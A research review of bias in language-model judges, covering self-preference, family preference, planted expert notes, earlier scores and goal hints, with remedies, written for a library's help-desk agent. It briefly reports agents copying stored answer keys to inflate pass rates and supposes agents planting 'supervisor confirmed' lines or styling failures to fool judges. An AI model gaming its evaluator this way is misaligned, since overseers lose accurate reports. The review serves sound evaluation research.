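| Llama 4 Scout | 79.2% | 67.8% | 1.17 | 77% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 59.7% | 61.5% | 0.97 | 74% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.83 | 65% |

The ratios on the instruction prompts were much smaller. Eleven of the twelve were above 1, but only two were clearly above it. GPT-5 had the highest ratio, 1.47, but that figure is based on 7 false passes among 32 failures, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.48 to 2.53.

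### How an accurate judge can have a ratio of 20

GPT-5 was the most accurate judge of code and also had by far the largest ratio. Its accuracy was measured over nearly 70,000 verdicts on code from all twelve models. GPT-5's own code failed only 337 tests, and GPT-5 wrongly passed 128 of them. Those 128 mistakes are about 0.2% of its verdicts, so they barely lower its accuracy.

The ratio is large mainly because GPT-5 rarely passed other families' failures. If it had passed its own failures at the same rate, it would have passed about 6 of the 337. The other 122 false passes raise its pass rate on the 5,685 tests by about two points. Llama 4 Scout has a ratio of only 1.17, but its code failed 2,905 tests, and the same calculation gives it an advantage of almost six points. A library comparing two agents should therefore look at both the ratio and the difference between the false-pass rates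 multiplied by the share of tests failed.

A strong model's mistakes may also be harder to spot, which would raise its ratio without any favouritism. To test this, Pombal and colleagues grouped the outputs by how accurately all twelve judges assessed them. In the two hardest groups reported for the four strongest models, GPT-5's ratio was still about 14. GPT-oss-120B's ratio fell from 5.97 to 1.13 in the harder of those groups, so difficulty may explain more of its result. They also looked only at tests that both GPT-5 and one other model had failed. GPT-5 was still 5.5 times as likely to pass its own failed output as Claude Sonnet 4.5's, though with only 209 such tests the interval runs from about 3 to 13.

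These checks make it unlikely that the high score was deserved, but they can't rule out that the judge shares the agent's mistakes. Two programs can fail the same test for different reasons. GPT-5 presumably wrote its program because the reasoning behind it seemed right, and that reasoning may still seem right when GPT-5 judges the program.

Another of their tests suggests that something more than shared mistakes is involved. The researchers asked nine open-weight judges (models that anyone can download) whether they had written each output. On code, the judges' combined ratio was 1.88 for their own outputs that they recognised and 0.72 for those they didn't. This fits an earlier finding by Panickssery and colleagues, described in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026), that judges that are better at recognising their own text also prefer it more strongly. However,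 outputs that a model recognises may also contain more of its typical mistakes.

More reasoning didn't lower the ratio either. On the instruction prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a ratio of 0.98 at its default setting. When the researchers set its reasoning effort to low, medium or high, its accuracy rose from 84% to about 92%, but its ratio also rose, to between 1.55 and 1.63.

The form of the question matters more. On the instruction prompts, self-preference was much stronger when judges picked the better of two outputs than when they checked criteria one by one. Checking them one by one had no clear advantage over asking a judge for the fraction of criteria met.

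### Medical criteria

No program can check the verdicts on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with physicians' rubrics, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority vote of five judges, one from each model family, as the reference. For each judge, they calculated how far its score for a model was above or below the reference, then subtracted the judge's average deviation over all the models. This removes the judge's general strictness or leniency and leaves a measure of how much it favours that particular model.

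Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, gave itself almost 11 points too many out of 100. It also gave 8.5 extra points to its larger relative Gemma 3 12B, and took 12.5 away from GPT-5. The paper's headline figure of "up to 10 points" comes from Gemma 3 4B's scores, so it does not describe a typical judge. GPT-5 gave itself 4.6 extra points and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave itself 1.5. Llama 4 Maverick was almost exactly neutral.

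Some judges were less likely to wrongly pass their own failures than those of unrelated models. Llama 4 Maverick had an overestimation ratio of 0.71 and Llama 4 Scout had one of 0.80. Claude Haiku 4.5 (0.90) and Qwen 3 4B (0.96) were also below 1. The Llama models had the lowest scores on HealthBench, which might have made their failures easier to see, but their ratios were almost the same (0.71 and 0.82) when the researchers compared them only with models of similar quality. A library therefore can't assume that every judge favours related models, or apply the same correction to every judge.

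The reference may also be unreliable. GPT-oss-120B was one of the five judges that set it, and its ratio was 1.00, which looks neutral. When the researchers left this OpenAI model out of the vote, its ratio rose to 1.26 and GPT-5's rose from 1.54 to 1.67. A panel that includes the judge or a related model can therefore hide some of the judge's bias. The reference could also make GPT-5 look more biased than it is, because GPT-5 had the highest HealthBench score of the twelve models and may sometimes have been right about its own answer when the majority was wrong.

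Self-preference was stronger in conversations about communication and emergency referrals, although the estimate for communication is very imprecise. It was also slightly stronger for criteria that deduct points for something bad. For the library, self-preference is probably a greater risk for a criterion about the agent's tone than for one about whether the agent sent a ticket.

### Does hiding the model's name help?

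One safeguard is to hide from the judge which model wrote each answer. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, using 620 questions that American physicians had asked while treating patients. Eight models answered every question, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba's Qwen family. Each model then ranked all the answers, shown in random order and without names, from best to worst.

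The main measure, Answer Rank Bias, is the average position that the other seven judges gave an answer minus the position given by the model that wrote it. If the other judges put an answer fifth on average and its own model puts it third, the bias is +2. All eight judges rank the same answer, so its quality alone doesn't raise the measure.

Without names, the average bias was +1.22 positions, and all eight judges favoured their own answers. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest bias, +2.94. It ranked its own answers at about 1.7 on average, while the other judges ranked them at about 4.7. Qwen 3.8 27B had the smallest bias, +0.32.

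Counting how often each judge preferred its own answer would have given a very different picture of bias, because that count also depends on how good the answer is. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above a competitor's 99.4% of the time, but the other judges usually ranked Opus first as well, so most of those wins were deserved. Its bias was +0.97. Qwen 3.8 27B preferred its own answer only 18.8% of the time, yet it still ranked that answer slightly higher than the other judges did.

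The Qwen result may reflect poor judging rather than favouritism. A judge that is bad at telling answers apart tends to push them all towards the middle of its ranking, which helps weak answers and hurts strong ones. Qwen's answers were the weakest of the eight. The same effect can't explain the results for Opus, whose answers were already near the top.

On 200 of the questions, the judges ranked the same answers again with the models' names visible. The average bias fell from 1.24 positions to 1.15, so hiding the names had not reduced self-preference. Ansari and colleagues think the judges respond to style, formatting or ways of reasoning, which remain when the names are hidden. Removing the scoring criteria also made little difference, with a bias of 1.26 on 100 questions where the judges ranked the answers by overall quality.

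The effect was smaller in conversations, which are closer to what a help desk produces. In 200 simulated consultations, each model played a doctor, and a model that took no part in the judging played the patient. The bias was between 0.53 and 0.62 positions and did not clearly change as the conversations got longer.

The study can't show which judges were right because physicians had not finished reviewing the answers. A model that ranks its own answer higher than the other judges do may have noticed a real strength. Ansari and colleagues also ran each condition only once, so they could not measure how much the rankings vary between runs. Still, removing the model's name from a library's transcripts may not remove the bias.

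### Related judges and the rankings they produce

The library's agent and judge may be different models from the same family. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) studied this case with four families of open-weight models (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi). No judge assessed its own answers. For each pair of families, judges from all four families compared the pair's answers to 194 prompts in both orders, producing 9,312 verdicts in total.

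A measure of a judge's bias toward its own model family can easily pick up answer quality instead. Of the four families, Qwen's answers were the best and Yi's were the worst. Qwen's judge gave Qwen's answers an average of 0.620, where 1 is a win and 0.5 a tie, and gave the other families 0.460. Yi's judge gave its own family 0.497 and the others 0.501. If quality is ignored, the difference of 0.160 suggests a strong bias in Qwen's judge, while Yi's judge looks fair.

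Awuni and colleagues instead kept the answers the same and compared the judges. Qwen's judge scored Qwen's answers 0.076 higher than the other three judges did on average (0.544). Yi's judge also scored Yi's answers 0.076 higher than the other three did on average (0.421). The advantage was 0.084 for Gemma and 0.034 for Llama, and the average over all four families was 0.067.

People also compared some of the answers without knowing which models had written them. Taking these preferences into account did not reduce the family effect. However, the two annotators whose labels were kept agreed on only 266 of 400 pairs, so the labels could have missed smaller differences in quality.

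Familiarity with the text may explain part of the effect. A language model assigns a probability to each successive piece of a text, and by this measure text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable, piece by piece, as other text. When Awuni and colleagues added predictability to their statistical model, the coefficient for family fell by 61%. They don't claim that familiarity causes the preference, because something else could make text both more predictable and more likely to be favoured. Pombal and colleagues found less support for this explanation, since on code the judges still favoured their own outputs among the most predictable texts.

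*GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) studied agents much like the library's. It tested 25 agents built on 14 models from six providers, with most models run at two temperature settings. The agents handled retail and airline requests from simulated customers. Judges scored the transcripts out of 7, and a separate check, done mostly by a program, established whether the agent had completed the task.

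Bodhwani and colleagues measured family preference by comparing scores from two judges, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and found a preference of 0.75. As an example with invented scores, suppose Opus gives the Claude agents 5.5 and GPT-5.5 gives them 4.2, a difference of 1.3. For the other agents, Opus gives 4.5 and GPT-5.5 gives 3.95, a difference of 0.55. Subtracting the second difference from the first leaves 0.75. The subtraction removes the effect of GPT-5.5 being stricter overall. It doesn't show that Opus was responsible for the whole 0.75, because the result would be the same if GPT-5.5 had been unfairly harsh on Claude agents.

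Despite this preference, Opus ranked the agents in almost the same order as the success check, with a rank correlation of 0.94, where 1 means identical order. The agents differed so much in quality that a 0.75-point preference rarely changed their order. But a preference of that size could still affect whether an agent gets into a library that accepts any agent scoring above 5.

Rankings of closely matched agents are less reliable. *Who Judges Matters* found that when a panel included a judge related to one of the two candidates, 18.5% of comparisons had a different result than with a balanced panel of judges from four model families. Family preference is probably only part of the reason, since the judges also changed their verdicts in more than half of the pairs when the candidates' order was reversed. In *GAUGE*, Opus preferred the less successful agent in fewer than 1% of pairs with clearly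 different success rates, but in 31% of pairs whose rates were less than ten percentage points apart. Some of these errors may come from chance variation in the success rates.

The four studies rule out different explanations:

| Study | What it compares | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pombal and colleagues, checkable tests | False passes on a judge's own outputs and on unrelated ones | A deserved high score; general leniency | Mistakes that judge and agent share |
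| Ansari and colleagues | Positions that different judges give the same answer | Better answers; the order of presentation | Whether the model or the other judges are right |
| Awuni and colleagues | Support for one family's answers from related and unrelated judges | Better answers, as far as people could tell | Shared mistakes and shared tastes |
| Bodhwani and colleagues | How far two judges differ on Claude agents and on others | Better agents; a stricter judge | Which of the two judges is biased |

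### Why agreement between judges can be weak evidence

If the library doubts a verdict, it can ask a second judge, but how much it learns depends on whether the two judges make the same mistakes. The first judge passes 95% of met criteria and 10% of unmet ones, so a pass is 9.5 times as likely when the agent met the criterion as when it didn't. If the second judge has the same error rates but makes its mistakes independently, two passes are 0.95²/0.10², or about 90 times, as likely. If the second judge always repeats the first judge's verdict, two passes are still only 9.5 times as likely, so the second verdict adds no information.

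Related judges are likely to be somewhere in between. *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (2026) studied what agents lose when they repeatedly rewrite their own instructions. Its main judge, an OpenAI model, labelled items from the original instructions as kept or lost. Another OpenAI model agreed with 87.2% of these labels, and Claude Haiku 5.5 agreed with 82.4%. The difference is small, and the two checking models also differ in ability, so it isn't good evidence of a family effect. The researchers also replaced the instructions with those for a different task, so that every item should have been marked as lost. Two of the judgments marked only 1.3% and 1.5% of the items as kept. This is stronger evidence than the agreement between judges, because judges with the same misconception could agree with each other but would still fail this test.

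A panel of judges from different model families should reduce self-preference, because only some of its members are related to any one agent. Suppose the library uses three judges, one of which is related to one of the two agents being compared. That judge wrongly passes 20% of the related agent's failures, and all the other false-pass rates are 10%. If the judges' mistakes are independent, a majority vote will wrongly pass 4.6% of the related agent's failures and 2.8% of the unrelated agent's. If both agents fail 40% of their tasks, the gap between their measured pass rates falls from four points with the related judge alone to less than one with the panel.

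Pombal and colleagues tested a majority vote of five judges from five families. On code, GPT-5 judging alone was 20.15 times as likely to pass its own failures as those of unrelated models. With the panel, the ratio was still 4.18. For Claude Sonnet 4.5's failures, the ratio fell from 1.78 to 1.29. The improvements on the instruction prompts were too small to distinguish from chance.

GPT-5 had only one of the five votes, so whenever it and the panel both passed one of GPT-5's failures, at least two other judges must have passed it too. The remaining ratio of 4.18 therefore can't come from GPT-5's self-preference alone. The judges made some of the same mistakes. On code tests that all twelve models had failed, the right verdict was always "not met", but the five judges still agreed more than chance would predict about which ones to pass.

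Pombal and colleagues conclude that including accurate judges in a panel matters more than including judges from different model families. Their evidence is weak because the regression they rely on predicts the average of the members' separate ratios, not the panel's own ratio, and that average rises with accuracy. A library would have to test its panel directly.

*GAUGE* gives a clearer example of judges from different model families sharing errors. Bodhwani and colleagues averaged the scores of four judges, two from Anthropic and two from OpenAI. The less successful agent got the higher average score in 27 of the 87 closely matched pairs, the same number as with the best single judge, because the judges tended to get the same pairs wrong. Leaving pairs unranked when their scores were too close lowered the error rate to 14.8% among the remaining pairs.

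Giving a judge more evidence helped, but adding more judges did not. A judge that saw only the conversation, as a customer would, was a poor guide to success. Of the conversations it rated as satisfying, 32.7% had failed, compared with 40.2% of all conversations. When a judge also saw the agent's actions and the customer's task, 20.0% of the conversations it accepted had failed. People who rated a separate sample were no better at telling success from failure. Of the conversations they found satisfying, 57.5% had failed, almost the same as the 57.3% in the whole sample. The library may therefore gain more from giving one judge the ticket log than from adding a second judge that reads only the chat.

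### When the judge's verdicts steer the agent

A biased score does more damage when a program uses it to change the agent. In a typical loop, a model proposes a new version of the agent's instructions and the judge scores some conversations. The program keeps the version with the higher score and repeats the process from there.

Any update that makes failures look more like successes can raise the score while the agent gets worse, and here the program keeps the change automatically. Suppose the current version has a true rate of 0.60 and scores 0.61, and a new version explains its actions in the style of the judge's model family, which raises the false-pass rate to 0.20. The new version then scores higher than the current one if its true rate is above 0.55.

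A constant bias is less harmful in such a loop, because on average it shrinks the differences between versions without reversing them. The danger is that the program can raise the score either by making the agent better or by making the agent's failures easier for the judge to miss. At a true success rate of 0.60 and a false-pass rate of 0.20, one more point of true success adds 0.75 points to the score, and one more point of false passes adds 0.40. The program can't distinguish these gains. It also gets no comments on the failures the judge missed, so nothing prompts it to fix them.

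Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, reports problems of this kind from several months of running such loops on contracts, legal compliance and code. In one case, agents found stored answer keys and copied them, which gave them a pass rate of 100% when their true capability was 68%. This was cheating rather than self-preference, but it shows that agents in a loop can exploit weaknesses in how they are scored. Wahi recommends treating the judge's verdict as advice and adding fixed checks that the judge can't overrule. The paper is one practitioner's account, so it doesn't establish how common such failures are.

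The same problem can affect what an agent keeps from earlier work. Some agents store skills, which are written instructions for recurring tasks, and discard those that often lead to failure. *The Blind Curator* (2026) argues that a biased judge can silently disable this process. When no correct answer is available, the agent has to rely on a judge to identify failing skills. If the judge passes failed attempts, the bad skills stay in use, and the agent may get worse without its scores showing it.

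Suppose the library's agent discards a skill when fewer than half of the conversations that use it pass. One skill, searching by title only, works in 45% of cases, and the judge passes 95% of real successes. With a false-pass rate of 0.10, the observed pass rate is 0.45 × 0.95 + 0.55 × 0.10 = 0.48, and the agent discards the skill. With a false-pass rate of 0.20, the observed rate is 0.54, and the agent keeps it. If the judge passed more than half of all failures, the agent would usually keep even a skill that never worked.

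Collecting more conversations would not remove this error. The library could detect the problem with the title-search skill by sampling conversations that used it and passed, then having a librarian repeat the searches by author and series.

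## Does an expected answer change the judge's verdict?

A judge from an unrelated model family can still be unfair if its prompt suggests a particular answer. The prompt often contains more than the conversation and the rubric. It may include a "likely failure" tag from a cheap model that screened the conversations first, a librarian's comment, or the score from an earlier run. Researchers test whether these additions change verdicts by having judges assess the same material with and without them.

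### One false note

The library's judge can look up tickets and catalogue results, but this access may not protect it from a misleading remark. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested four judges with similar access: Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3 235B and GPT-OSS-120B. Each assessed about 980 trajectories from five datasets, in which agents had edited databases, sorted files, researched questions on the web, worked in a command-line terminal or fixed bugs in real software. Checks independent of the judges established whether each agent had succeeded.

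In the uncued run, a judge assessed a trajectory three times and the majority verdict counted. In the cued run, it assessed the same trajectory three more times, with one sentence about an invented expert review added to its instructions. According to this sentence, a domain expert had already reviewed the trajectory and "determined with confidence" the opposite of the judge's uncued verdict. If the judge had passed the agent, the expert had supposedly found some requirements unmet, and if the judge had failed it, the expert had supposedly found them all met.

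Brown and colleagues call a change from a right verdict to a wrong one a harmful flip. The note always contradicted the judge, so it was true whenever the judge had been wrong. This meant there were also helpful flips, from wrong to right. The table pools results from the five datasets.

| Judge | Right verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected | Accuracy without note | Accuracy with note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
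| Claude Opus 4.7 | 38% | 65% | 76.3% | 62.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 28% | 42% | 70.5% | 62.8% |
| Qwen3 235B | 24% | 46% | 72.1% | 67.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11% | 33% | 74.7% | 75.1% |

The paper's headline loss of "up to 40%" of correct verdicts matches the average for Opus when each dataset counts equally. Losses on single datasets varied much more. Qwen3 lost 36 of its 47 correct verdicts on the database tasks (77%), while Sonnet lost only 10 of 393 on the software bugs (3%). Sonnet was also the agent in those bug-fixing trajectories, so self-preference may have helped it keep its correct verdicts.

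Opus was the most accurate judge without the note and, narrowly, the least accurate with it. A library that tested candidate judges only on prompts without the note would have picked Opus, the judge that the note affected most.

All four judges changed their verdicts more often when the note was true than when it was false, so the evidence still had some effect. However, the trajectories a judge gets wrong are probably also the harder ones, and an uncertain verdict may be easier to change in either direction.

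Some of the harmful flips would have happened without any note. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-4.1 compared two models' answers to 500 prompts twice, with nothing changed between runs. The total score moved by about one point, but the outcome changed on 21.2% of the prompts. Brown and colleagues take majorities, which makes such chance changes less common but doesn't eliminate them. If a judge gives the right verdict on a trajectory in 80% of its runs, a majority of three is right about 90% of the time, so roughly one in ten correct majority verdicts will be wrong in the next three runs. Since the harmful flip rate counts only changes from right to wrong, chance can only raise it. Chance makes little difference to the 38% for Opus, but it could account for much of a rate near 10%.

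### Wording, source and direction

The expert's confident note is cruder than most remarks that a library would leave in a prompt, so Brown and colleagues also tried a weak one, in which a reviewer who had "only skimmed this quickly" thought the agent might not have finished the task. The weak note overturned 11% of correct verdicts on average across the judges and datasets, compared with 31% for the confident note. Pooling the trajectories instead of averaging the datasets gives 8% for the weak note. Without a second run without a note, we can't tell how much of the 11% is due to chance, though the result may prove, as Brown and colleagues believe it does, that even a casual remark does harm.

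To find out which words matter, they gave Sonnet 4.6 failed trajectories and a list of seven or nine kinds of error, and asked which errors each trajectory contained. They then repeated this with notes about the listed errors. They measured the share of previously unmarked errors that the judge marked after reading a note. For example, if the judge marks two of seven errors without a note and three more with one, it has added three of the remaining five, or 60%.

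| Property of the note | Version | Share of remaining errors added |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | States that the errors are present | 65% |
| | Flags the errors for the judge to verify | 22% |
| Source | Domain expert | 80% |
| | No source | 62% |
| | Automated checker | 54% |
| | Earlier language-model judge | 38% |
| Confidence | "Definitely" | 62% |
| | "Likely" | 41% |
| | "Possibly" | 22% |

For the library, "Check whether the agent opened anyone else's record" should therefore be a safer instruction than "This agent opened somebody else's record". But the results come from a single judge, and nobody had established which errors the trajectories contained, so some of the added marks may have been right.

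The position of the note mattered too. The strongest wording added 77% of the remaining errors when it was in the judge's instructions, 66% in a message after the trajectory, and 43% as a line within the trajectory. The last figure calls for caution because the agent writes much of the trajectory. A help-desk agent that ends its conversations with "A supervisor has confirmed that this is resolved" might influence the judge without anyone planning it. However, Brown and colleagues tested only claims of error in that position.

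Notes that claimed failure were usually more effective than notes that claimed success. On the database tasks, they overturned 61% of the relevant correct verdicts, compared with 34% for claims of success. In web research, the figures were 53% and 14%. On the bug-fixing tasks, claims of success were more effective, at 36% compared with 21% for claims of failure. Brown and colleagues suspect that success was easier to believe there because the trajectories showed the agents' own tests passing.

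A false "likely failure" tag is therefore more likely to change a verdict than a false "looks fine" tag. The false "looks fine" tag may still be more harmful to the library, because its effects are harder to detect. A librarian who investigates failures will soon notice if the judge failed a good conversation, but nobody may ever reread a conversation that passed despite a breach of privacy.

### What the judges did with the note

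Brown and colleagues took each cued run that ended in a harmful flip, compared it with the judge's uncued run on the same trajectory, and sorted the flips into three types.

In over-trust, the judge investigates much as it does without the note, reaches the same conclusion, and then changes its verdict to match the note. One agent had to add 200 customer records to a database. The cued judge counted the records, checked several of them and concluded that the work was correct. It then failed the agent, writing that it deferred to the expert's judgment.

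A judge hallucinates when it invents evidence for the new verdict. One judge confirmed that an agent had sorted nine files correctly by size, then claimed that the agent had worked in a backup folder and left the real one untouched. The judge's own check had shown that the agent had worked in the folder to be assessed.

Under-investigation means that the judge stops investigating too early. An agent had to analyse a database of about 300,000 employees but instead made up tables with 12 rows and analysed those. The uncued judge counted the rows in the real tables, discovered the substitution and rated the work 25 out of 100 for completeness. The cued judge, which had read that the work was complete, looked only at the invented tables. It noticed that they seemed to contain sample data, called this a minor concern and gave a rating of 95.

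Three people independently classified 97 harmful flips on the pass-or-fail question. By majority, they attributed 73% to over-trust, 18% to under-investigation and 9% to hallucination. A panel of three language models classified a larger set that also included ratings of completeness and other qualities. It attributed 75% of Opus's flips and 67% of Sonnet's to over-trust, and found a more even mixture for the two open-weight judges. The panel tends to overuse the hallucination label, which it chose for 26 of the 97 flips that people had also labelled, compared with 9 for the people.

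The two Claude judges were somewhat more likely to flip when they took more steps (correlations of 0.21 and 0.23). Brown and colleagues conclude that telling such a judge to look harder will not solve the problem. But they did not vary the number of steps themselves. Difficult trajectories take longer to check and leave more room for doubt, which could produce the same correlation even if extra checking helped.

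The judge in the database example reported that it had deferred, but other judges can be influenced without mentioning it. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found that verdicts shifted when labels attributed an answer to an expert, another person or a language model. The expert label had the largest effect. The judges' written explanations almost never mentioned the labels, so a library can't rule out such influence by searching the explanations for the reviewer's name.

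### Four remedies

Brown and colleagues tried four remedies on Sonnet 4.6:

- A one-line warning that any earlier review may be unreliable and that the judge should reach its own conclusion from the evidence.
- A checklist that makes the judge work out the requirements and cite something it observed for each.
- A page of advice on checking evidence, which a model distilled from the judge's past runs.
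- A second pass, without tools, that audits each "fail" verdict and overturns it if it cites no specific failure.

The last column of the table assumes a judge that is right on 75 of 100 trajectories without a note. It gives the number of wrong verdicts the notes correct minus the number of right verdicts they make wrong.

| Remedy | Harmful flips | Helpful flips | Net change per 100 verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
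| None | 18% | 30% | −6.0 |
| One-line warning | 5% | 12% | −0.8 |
| Evidence checklist | 16% | 19% | −7.3 |
| Learned advice | 8% | 13% | −2.8 |
| Second-pass audit | 16% | 29% | −4.8 |

The warning was the best of the four remedies and takes almost no effort to add. It recovers most of the lost accuracy, even though, as Brown and colleagues stress, it lowered the rate of helpful flips (wrong to right) by 18 percentage points and the rate of harmful flips (right to wrong) by only 13. The net effect is still positive because the judge started with three times as many right verdicts as wrong ones. The checklist would leave the judge slightly less accurate than no remedy.

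The audit had so little effect for two reasons. It examines only "fail" verdicts, so it can't correct a judge that wrongly passed an agent. It also accepts any specific failure the judge cites, and a judge that has reinterpreted its evidence can usually cite one.

Losing helpful flips matters when the note led the judge to investigate better. In one case, an agent claimed a director's published list of favourite films included a title that wasn't on it. The website blocked the judge in both runs. The uncued judge assumed the claim was plausible and passed the agent, while the cued judge found an archived copy of the list and correctly failed the agent. About a third of the helpful flips came from better investigation like this. In most of the others, the judge reinterpreted evidence it already had or adopted a verdict that happened to be right.

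The figures probably overstate how well the remedies work, because the researchers knew which kind of note the remedies had to resist. The warning mentions earlier reviews, and the learned advice includes a line that an expert's earlier review is not evidence. These sentences might not help against a hint that nobody anticipated, such as a rubric that describes one kind of failure in much more detail than the others.

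### Earlier scores

A number from an earlier round can influence a judge even if no expert stands behind it. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had eight models rate 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. The texts were summaries, code reviews, pieces of creative writing and answers to factual questions, all of moderate to good quality. Each judge rated every text under three conditions:

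1. The judge saw only the task, the text and the rubric.
2. It also read that the text was a revision.
3. It read that the text was a revision, along with an attempt number and an earlier score.

The earlier scores were random numbers below the pass mark, but the judges were not told this. The table compares the third condition with the first for five of the eight models. Cohen's d is the change in the average score divided by the typical spread of the scores.

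| Judge | Change in average score | Cohen's d | Change in share of texts passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.71 | −0.44 | −22.3 points |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −0.67 | −14.4 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −0.25 | −4.4 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −0.71 | −3.1 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | −0.02 | +4.2 points |

Seven of the eight judges gave clearly lower scores in the third condition. For Llama 3.1 8B, neither change was distinguishable from zero. The average drop was 0.05 for code reviews and about 0.3 for the other three kinds of text.

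Anchoring normally means that a number pulls an estimate towards itself, so an earlier score of 1.0 should lower the new score more than a 3.9 would. GPT-4.1 showed this pattern on one summary, where each extra point in the earlier score raised the new score by about 0.27. On a piece of creative writing, seeing an earlier score lowered GPT-4.1's average from 5.00 to 4.36, but the size of that score made almost no difference. The judge seems to have reacted to the mention of a failed attempt rather than the number. Telling GPT-4.1 only that the text was a revision, without giving a score, lowered the average to 4.80.

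The study can't isolate the effect of the earlier score, because the third condition also added an attempt number. It also didn't test a high earlier score, so we don't know whether one would have made the judges more generous.

Kapetanovic and colleagues tested two remedies on the summary. Without either, the earlier-score information lowered GPT-4.1's rating by 0.43. The drop was 0.46 when they told the model to ignore earlier scores and attempt numbers, and 0.63 when they told it to analyse each criterion step by step before scoring. With the instruction to ignore earlier scores, the size of the earlier score no longer affected the rating, but the judge still marked the text down. That instruction also raised ratings both with and without the earlier-score information, so anyone who looked only at the ratings with it would have seen a rise from 3.82 to 4.04 and thought the remedy had worked.

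The warning worked better on a different task. People had sorted 441 samples from a company's system for checking messaging campaigns against its rules, using three classes. GPT-4.1 reclassified the 219 samples that the original classifier had got right. Its accuracy was 76.3% without an earlier label and 68.5% when shown a deliberately wrong one. With the warning, accuracy was 74.4% in both cases. Step-by-step analysis did not clearly help, since the wrong label still lowered accuracy from 68.0% to 62.6%.

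The original classifier had mislabeled all of the other 222 samples. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of them when it worked without the old labels, but only 11.3% when it saw those labels. With the warning, it corrected 29.7% without the labels and 22.5% with them, so the old labels still prevented some corrections. A library that passed labels from one judge to the next would lose corrections in the same way. Kapetanovic and colleagues recommend leaving such information out of the prompt wherever the workflow allows it.

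### Telling the judge what the score is for

A remark can also influence a score without giving an answer. In *Seeing the Goal, Missing the Truth*, Cao, Jiang and Xu (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, transcripts of large American companies' earnings calls and asked it to rate the sentiment about each company's business from −1 to 1. The "goal-blind" prompt asked only for the score. The "goal-aware" prompt added one sentence to this, saying that the score would later help to predict the company's stock return for a given month.

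To compare the two sets of scores, Cao and colleagues calculated what an investor would have earned by buying the highest-scoring 20% of companies and shorting the lowest-scoring 20%. Before October 2023, this strategy would have earned 1.55% a month with the goal-aware scores and 1.07% with the goal-blind scores. After that date, it would have earned 2.27% and 2.24%, so the advantage of the goal-aware scores almost disappeared.

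The model's knowledge cutoff is October 2023, so its training data contain nothing later. For earlier months, the data could include what happened to the companies after the calls. The extra sentence apparently led the model to draw on patterns connected with the companies' later returns when it rated the transcripts. For months after the cutoff, it had no such knowledge. If the sentence had simply made the model read more carefully, the advantage should have lasted after the cutoff. The transcripts did not become less informative either, because the goal-blind scores predicted returns about equally well before and after the cutoff.

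The competitive-pressure scores, which the researchers used to predict company earnings, showed a similar but statistically weaker pattern. In a later version of the paper, Cao and colleagues add that instructions in the prompt could not fully remove the bias and that unintended hints earlier in a conversation could also cause it. The library can avoid such earlier hints by starting a new conversation with the judge for every trajectory.

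The finding may not carry over to judges of agents. GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024 and is much weaker than current judges. More importantly, the explanation depends on outcomes in the model's training data, which would not include what patrons did after last week's help-desk conversations. There is also no correct sentiment score, so the study shows that the scores moved closer to the returns, but not that they described the calls less accurately. The risk would be greater if a library tested its agent on a public set of tasks, because the judge might have been trained on the published answers and base its scores on them.

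In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) had three models mark the same 1,520 responses as safe or unsafe, first with neutral instructions and then with an added sentence about the consequences of the scores. The stated consequence was either retraining or permanent shutdown for the model that wrote the responses if scores were low, or its release to millions of users if they were high. The largest change was in a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which marked 33.1% of one set of subtly harmful responses as unsafe with neutral instructions, but only 23.3% when told that high scores would lead to release.

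The evidence for a general effect is weaker than it looks. Gupta and colleagues count 58 of 72 comparisons as lenient, but that count includes some in which nothing changed. Their significance test also treats the comparisons as independent, although groups of three share the same neutral run. For openly harmful responses, the changes went in both directions. Still, a keyword search of DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning found no mention of the consequences in any of 4,560 judgments. If the library's board will use the scores to decide whether to keep the agent, the judge's prompt doesn't need to mention it.

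### Confirmation bias or deference?

Brown and colleagues call every effect of their note "confirmation bias". By Nickerson's definition, a judge shows confirmation bias only if it seeks or interprets evidence in a way that favours the expected answer. Some of the results fit this definition better than others.

| Result | Best description | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The judge that stopped at the 12-row tables | Biased search | It skipped a check that the uncued judge had made |
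| The judge that invented a problem with the folder | Biased interpretation | It had the right evidence and added a false reading of it |
| The judge that counted 200 records and failed the agent | Deference | It read the evidence correctly and adopted the expert's verdict anyway |
| Lower ratings after a low earlier score | Biased weighing or deference | The judge had nothing to search, and the ratings don't show how it reached them |
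| Sentiment scores that moved towards returns | Neither | The extra sentence gave no expected answer for any company |
| More lenient safety verdicts | Neither | The judge learned the consequences of a verdict, not which verdict to expect |

Over-trust is the hardest type to classify because Brown and colleagues include both plain deference to the expert and harsher weighing of the same facts. One agent had to find five East Asian instruments in a museum's collection and called one of them a huqin, while the museum calls it an erhu. Both the uncued and cued judges found that the erhu belongs to the huqin family, but the uncued judge considered the name close enough, while the cued judge considered it a factual error. The cued judge weighed the same fact more harshly, as confirmation bias predicts, and did not cite the expert as its reason. The example is only an illustration, since one of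 the three uncued runs had also failed the agent. The published percentages don't separate such cases from plain deference, so we can't say how much of the over-trust is confirmation bias.

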